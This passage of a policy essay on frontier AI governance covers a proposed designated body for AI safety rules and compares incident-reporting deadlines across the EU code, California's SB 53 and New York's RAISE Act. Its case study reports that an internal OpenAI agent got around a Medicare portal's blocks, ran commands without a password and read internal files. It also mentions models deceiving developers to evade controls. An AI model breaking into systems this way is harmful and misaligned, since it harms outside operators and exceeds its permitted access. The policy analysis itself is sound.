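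The two authors show that clear, stable and public classifications can sustain a boycott under their assumptions. They don't show that every item on this list is necessary, or explain how people come to choose one institution over another. Classifications also look hard to keep stable when AI tests go out of date in months. But the two authors expect a good institution to leave room for unforeseen cases, so a standards body could probably change its tests often if it kept choosing them in the same way.

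A more serious weakness is that a boycott in the model succeeds only if both buyers join, so neither can rely on the other to boycott alone. With thirty countries, each could hope that the other twenty-nine would be enough.

The cases fit the theory fairly well. After ICAO's auditors criticised Thailand, other governments restricted Thai airlines without anyone ordering them to. In the beef dispute, the boycott was too small, since only the United States and Canada retaliated against Europe.

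In 2023 Hadfield applied this thinking to AI by proposing, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, that countries keep a register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but the model would not have to pass any test to be registered. Companies that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, as employers do if they fail to check that a new worker is allowed to work. Thousands of customers would therefore do much of the checking, and foreign developers would have to register to sell to them. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration to stop companies from using the model. The state would still impose the penalties, so the scheme is more conventional than the theory allows for.

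Hadfield has also studied, with Sarkar and other colleagues, whether AI agents can recognise an authority. They placed an agent built on a language model in a fruit-harvesting game with other agents programmed to behave in set ways. Institutions in the game announced which kinds of harvesting were acceptable. Adding a module for learning norms made the agent quicker to work out which institution the others obeyed, and better at ignoring one that nobody obeyed. Because the others' behaviour was fixed, the experiment reveals little about how an institution gains authority. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and two co-authors called for new institutions to classify conduct for AI systems, and for agents that help to enforce the rules.

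### Deciding what the words mean

A body can gain considerable power without writing rules if others let it decide what existing rules mean. The legal scholar Ingo Venzke calls this semantic authority in *How Interpretation Makes International Law* (2012). One of his examples is the UN's refugee agency, which cannot amend the 1951 Refugee Convention but has greatly influenced whom governments and courts count as a refugee.

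The WTO's Appellate Body used this kind of authority when it decided that "based on" a standard did not mean "conform to" it. That decision determined how much a Codex vote constrained WTO members. The phrase "state of the art" in the AI Act gives a similar opportunity to whichever experts the Commission and the courts believe. The Tallinn experts had less influence, because many governments accepted their rule against violating sovereignty but decided for themselves what counted as a violation.

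An institution's authority over what legal terms mean tends to grow as others use its definitions. Once one court has adopted a definition, lawyers cite it because they expect the next court to adopt it too, and judges converge on it. This probably explains part of the International Law Commission's success. A tribunal that quotes Article 25 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility hardly needs to defend its test for necessity, as it would if it had invented one. But an interpreter needs a text to interpret, so no reading of "state of the art" will oblige a government to require tests if it has never promised to.

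### Five simpler explanations

This theory may be unnecessary if people simply follow experts, bodies with a mandate, or whoever controls a large market, though each of these explanations has at least one case against it. Nine cases are too few to show which factor matters most, partly because the factors often occur together. ICAO, for example, had a treaty, the threat of lost routes and American support.

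Expertise does not predict very well which declarations are followed. The Basel Committee's rough figure of 8 per cent spread around the world, while further scientific reviews did not end the Codex deadlock over the dairy hormone.

A mandate from governments seems to help, since judges treat the International Law Commission, which has one, as more than a group of professors. Yet the Tallinn group had no such mandate, and most governments that have published national positions since then accept its sovereignty rule. The Red Cross had a request from governments, but the United States still rejected its method.

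The Codex food standards became far more influential once binding trade law referred to them. But the Basel Accord on bank capital spread without a treaty, and Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef even after losing a dispute under a treaty that refers to Codex. Such a reference lets the winner of a dispute retaliate lawfully, though a government that cares enough about its rule may accept the retaliation rather than change it.

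Market pressure best explains why airlines and banks followed international standards, and it gives Meta a reason to study a code it refused to sign. It doesn't explain why tribunals apply the articles on state responsibility, since no country loses customers by ignoring them. Market pressure can also weaken a standard, as it did when Europe delayed part of Basel III to wait for the United States.

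Powerful governments seem to be better at sustaining a standard than at imposing one. The Basel Accord and ICAO both had American support from the start. But other governments accepted the Tallinn rule on sovereignty despite British and American objections, and the United States could not get its hormone-treated beef into Europe.

How much American opposition would damage an AI standard depends on the problem the standard addresses. If other countries agreed on a common form for reporting incidents, American companies that wanted to sell there could fill it in even if the US government objected. If they agreed to test models and delay the dangerous ones, a large country that waived the tests would make it more expensive for the others to keep requiring them.

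## Could a designated body declare safety rules for frontier AI?

Even without a world legislature, governments could name one body and agree in advance to treat its published rules on frontier AI as the common reference. They would keep their own inspectors, courts and penalties. Developers could make the same commitment in their safety frameworks. The body would decide what the common rules are but could not impose them, so a government could decline to apply a rule it disliked.

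California has a small version of a designated body for AI incident reporting. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are roughly equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then comply with the state's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow the designated text, but it breaks state law if it doesn't follow that text. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

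New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar clause. Both clauses cover only federal texts, but guidance qualifies. If a federal agency issued guidance adopting an international rule, both states could give the rule legal effect without passing new laws.

### Designing the body

Governments should probably appoint the body's members, because they are unlikely to defer to people they had no part in choosing. They could limit how many members share a nationality or an employer, as the UN scientific panel does. Developers could nominate experts and give evidence without voting. The body would need engineers to estimate how long it takes to trace an AI agent's activity, and lawyers to judge whether states accept a duty to report it.

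The body should publish its evidence with each rule, as the Red Cross did, and label each provision as existing law, a proposal or a technical specification. Much of the best evidence will be confidential. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, although California must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027 and New York from 2028. The body would need access to at least some of the reports themselves.

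Members of the body will sometimes disagree. The International Court of Justice publishes dissenting opinions, but the EU's Court of Justice does not. Published dissents would help outsiders judge how firm a rule is, but reluctant governments could also quote them. Publishing them still seems better, provided the rule itself is more specific than the Tallinn Manual's rule on sovereignty.

Rules also need different lifetimes. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, *Safety & Security Chapter*. A safety test should lapse unless the body renews it, perhaps every year, because an outdated test can give false assurance. An old reporting deadline is still useful, so it should stay in force until the body replaces it.

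A government that departs from a rule should have to publish what it will do instead and why, much as ICAO's members must report their differences. ICAO treats silence as acceptance, but a body without a treaty could not, so it should list the governments that have adopted each rule.

### Three deadlines for one break-in

Suppose the body starts with a deadline for reporting that an AI agent has entered an outside system without permission. It would find three existing texts that might apply:

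| Text | Reportable event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident", defined almost identically | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

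If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York both require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU code's other deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. If a developer lost control of a model and this killed someone, the developer would have ten days to report it under the EU code, 15 in California and three in New York, unless others were still in danger.

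*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes New York's law as otherwise quite similar to California's. A careful company could cope with the different deadlines by reporting everything within 72 hours, but it would still have to work out which events count. The American laws define critical incidents very narrowly. Nearly all involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

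### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

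The damage appears to have been slight. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

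OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and staff noticed it a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

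OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. If the reporting deadlines had run from 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August under California's law. It reported two weeks after the last of these dates.

But none of the three texts clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. New York's law was not yet in force. Based on what has been disclosed, the incident did not meet California's definition, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around the portal's controls without deceiving OpenAI. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also fell outside SB 53.

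The EU code more plausibly covers the breach, because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could argue that this breach was not serious, or that the AI Act does not cover an internal agent in testing. Even if the code applied, OpenAI's report would have gone to authorities in Europe. California might not have shared a report with other countries either, because SB 53 authorises the state to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

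### What a common deadline would change

A designated body could close these gaps by, for example, requiring developers to report within 72 hours when they learn, or have good reason to suspect, that their agent has bypassed someone else's access controls without permission. The developer would have to tell both the system's operator and a round-the-clock government contact in the operator's country. The rule would not cover the visits the agent may also have made to three other Australian health and crime-statistics sites, since, according to Marles, it apparently used them normally and saw only public information.

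The body would have a practical reason to choose a 72-hour limit, because New York can designate only a federal text that is at least about as strict as its own rule. Guidance with a five-day limit would probably not qualify. A 72-hour limit would also satisfy California, although the guidance would still have to cover the other critical incidents in the two laws. In Europe, the code's signatories accept that they may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters.

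If Australia had made this rule law before the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Services Australia could then have started repairing the portal before someone with worse intentions found the same flaw. Its operations centre already ran 24 hours a day, so reporting to it directly might also have avoided the delay in the public inbox.

Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI noticed would have taken better monitoring, not a reporting deadline. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Australia's government had not noticed the intruder either, and promised to investigate why.

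The body's rule would also not be compulsory until Australia made it so. The government plans to legislate a duty to report incidents "rapidly", but has not defined the term, according to Piper Alderman. The parliamentary committee on AI has since called for clear deadlines, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia could adopt the 72-hour deadline from the body's text.

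A designated body would also have to decide what happens to a company that reports its own failure. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry committee wants to bar regulators from using information in compulsory reports to impose penalties, but let them investigate independently. A government review has suggested considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Both ideas are reasonable, but a company that fears prosecution may be slower to write down what its agent did. A common reporting deadline would work better if governments also agreed on the protection the committee proposes.

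### Too little practice to restate

Lawyers could object that there is almost no existing law for the body to declare. Two of the three reporting rules come from states within one country, and one of those has not taken effect. No court would find that these rules establish an international custom, so a body that announced a 72-hour duty as existing law would be making new law.

The objection is right about custom, but the body doesn't have to claim that a custom exists. It could call the deadline a proposal, and governments would follow it because they had agreed to use the body's texts, not because it accurately described their past behaviour. This is still somewhat like legislating, except that each government could depart from the rule, and its own parliament or regulator would decide whether to make it binding. That freedom would be less useful to a country whose companies lost customers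 abroad whenever it departed from the rule.

Reporting rules also have more precedent than rules on most other AI questions. Since 2018, EU data-protection law has required organisations to report many personal data breaches within 72 hours. Governments can also agree quickly on a duty to notify after a frightening accident. In April 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that requires its parties to notify countries that a nuclear accident may affect. The treaty sets no limit in hours, but governments could agree on it without first agreeing on how to build a safe reactor.

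AI laws are also converging without a designated body. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million for large developers. New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Convergence may therefore mean settling on the milder rule, which is a reason for someone to declare a common rule on its merits.

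A body that tried to declare how dangerous a model is allowed to be would have much less precedent to rely on. No government has adopted a comparable limit, and any number would be the members' own judgment about acceptable risk. The body should not declare such a limit at first.

### Rules that go out of date

Any code for frontier AI will become outdated, as is already happening with the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. The chairs of the EU's code wrote their chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. When they finished in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

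The example also suggests which rules will last. A threshold based on computing power can become outdated as developers change how they train models, which they do constantly, but a duty to report that an agent broke into someone's server will still make sense. The body could therefore keep thresholds and tests in annexes that expire.

Governments would still have to turn each new annex into national law. US federal agencies can incorporate only a particular edition of an outside text into their regulations, so a revised test has no effect in the United States until an agency adopts the new edition. Governments could avoid some of this delay by putting the tests in guidance, but the tests would then be easier to ignore.

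The body would also need people who know what is happening inside the leading laboratories. The code's chairs thought the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit and praised Britain's AI Security Institute for recruiting from the large developers by offering unusually high pay for government. If the body had a famous chair but only six staff, its tests would quickly become obsolete.

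The objection remains strong for tests of dangerous capabilities, even with a good staff, because a test may stop working before the members finish discussing it. The body might do better to declare how evaluators should choose and retire tests, and let the testing institutes pick the tests.

### Capture and boycott

Companies and governments would have more reason to influence a body once they had promised to follow its rules. Developers know the most about frontier AI and can afford to send an expert to every meeting. Governments that expected to lose could refuse to take part, as the United States probably would if the body looked like the global governance its officials have rejected.

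The remedies for these two dangers conflict. If governments excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, the body would lose much of its expertise and the companies might ignore it. If governments gave the United States and China vetoes to keep them involved, either country could block a rule its companies disliked. The industry's planned Standards Authority could contribute technical drafts, but it would be a poor choice as the designated body because the companies bound by the rules would have chosen its leaders.

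Governments could reduce the danger of capture by designating the body for a fixed term, such as five years, and requiring members to publish their financial interests. If renewal required the support of both importing countries and the countries where developers are based, the body would find it risky to favour either group. This safeguard would be weak if the captured rules also suited most governments.

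An American boycott would weaken a reporting deadline less than it would weaken a rule that delayed dangerous models, because other countries could still impose the deadline on companies that sell in their markets. But the body would lose its easiest route into Californian and New York law, since federal guidance would never adopt its text. It would also get no evidence from federal testers.

### Companies must comply, but states are responsible

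Governments would make these promises, but companies run the agents. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does, so an OpenAI agent's break-in does not count as an American attack on Australia. But international law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control don't seriously harm other states, a duty lawyers call due diligence. A state that fails to take that care can be at fault even when a company did the damage, but severe damage alone is not a breach.

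In the classic case, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and set detailed controls on the smelter's emissions. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled on a case in which two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters. The judges found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

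A declared standard could help because reasonable care depends on what people know at the time. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. They said that measures once considered diligent may become inadequate as knowledge improves, and that riskier activities require more care. The International Seabed Authority had recently required "best environmental practices" in its rules for one kind of mineral, but not in its older rules for another. The judges treated these practices as part of the general duty of diligence.

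The AI body would lack the treaty power that lets the International Seabed Authority make rules for seabed mining. But in its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that non-binding standards also help determine what diligence requires. A 72-hour deadline for reporting break-ins could carry similar weight if many governments had adopted it. A government that never required its developers to report break-ins would then have to explain why its own approach was just as careful.

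Using the duty this way faces serious obstacles. Courts developed it mostly for physical harm, such as pollution, and governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan accept that it does, while Britain and the United States have said there is not enough state practice to establish such a rule. The harm must also be significant, and the state must usually have known of the danger or had reason to know.

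Australia would therefore have a weak claim against the United States over the Medicare portal. The agent took little of value, and nothing public suggests that American officials knew of the danger in June. They would find it harder to claim ignorance after a more damaging attack in 2027, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by their models. Australia could then cite the declared deadline as one precaution the United States knew about but did not take. It would still need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States is unlikely to consent to that.

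Domestic law would be a much simpler remedy for companies that sell in Australia. Due diligence matters more when an agent comes from a developer with no customers, offices or assets there. Australia could not threaten to shut that developer out of its market, so it would have to ask the developer's home government to act, and could use the declared rule to explain its request.
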